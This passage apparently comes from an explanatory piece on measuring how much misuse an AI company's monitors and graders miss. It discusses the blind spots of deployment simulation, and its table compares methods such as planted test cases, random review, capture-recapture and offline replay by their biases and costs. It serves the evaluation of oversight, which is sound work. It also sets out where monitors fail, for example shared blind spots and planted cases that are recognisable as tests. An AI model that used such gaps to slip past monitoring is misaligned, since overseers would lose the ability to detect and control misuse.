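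An accurate forecast doesn't show how many forbidden replies the grader missed. Suppose a new model gives a forbidden answer in 40 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches half of them. The forecast and the measured rate would both be 20 per 100,000, so the forecast would look perfect. OpenAI could measure the grader's misses by planting replies it knows are forbidden among the simulated ones.

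The simulation also measures what the model does, but a misuse monitor has to recognise what users are doing. All the users' messages come from past traffic, so it can't include a kind of fraud that people attempt only once the new model makes it possible.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What it estimates | Main bias | Cost | Stages tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted cases | Detection rate on the planted cases | Cases may be easier or harder than real misuse, or recognisable as tests | Writing and running realistic cases, reviewers' time, possible harm | Every stage up to the point where the company intercepts the case |
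| Random review | Amount of real misuse missed | Reviewers overlook rare or subtle cases | Very high when misuse is rare, plus a loss of privacy | The monitor, and later stages if the sample includes dismissed flags |
| Review weighted by score | Amount of real misuse missed | Same as random review, and unstable if much of the misuse has low scores | Lower than random review | Same as random review |
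| Letting cases through | Share of blocked cases that were harmless | The truth about a case may never emerge | Real harm to victims | The decision to block |
| Capture-recapture | Total amount of misuse | Too low when detectors share blind spots | Low if a second detector already exists | The detectors compared |
| Outside reports | Individual misses, without a rate | People report only what they notice | Low, apart from investigating each report | Every stage, including routes with no monitor |
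| Offline replay | Detection rate on stored or synthetic cases | Stored cases are mostly ones the system caught, and the copy may differ from the live system | Low | The monitor and any automated filters included |
| Deployment simulation | How often a new model will misbehave | The graders' misses stay hidden, and the replay may differ from live use | Computing power and access to real conversations | None of the live stages |
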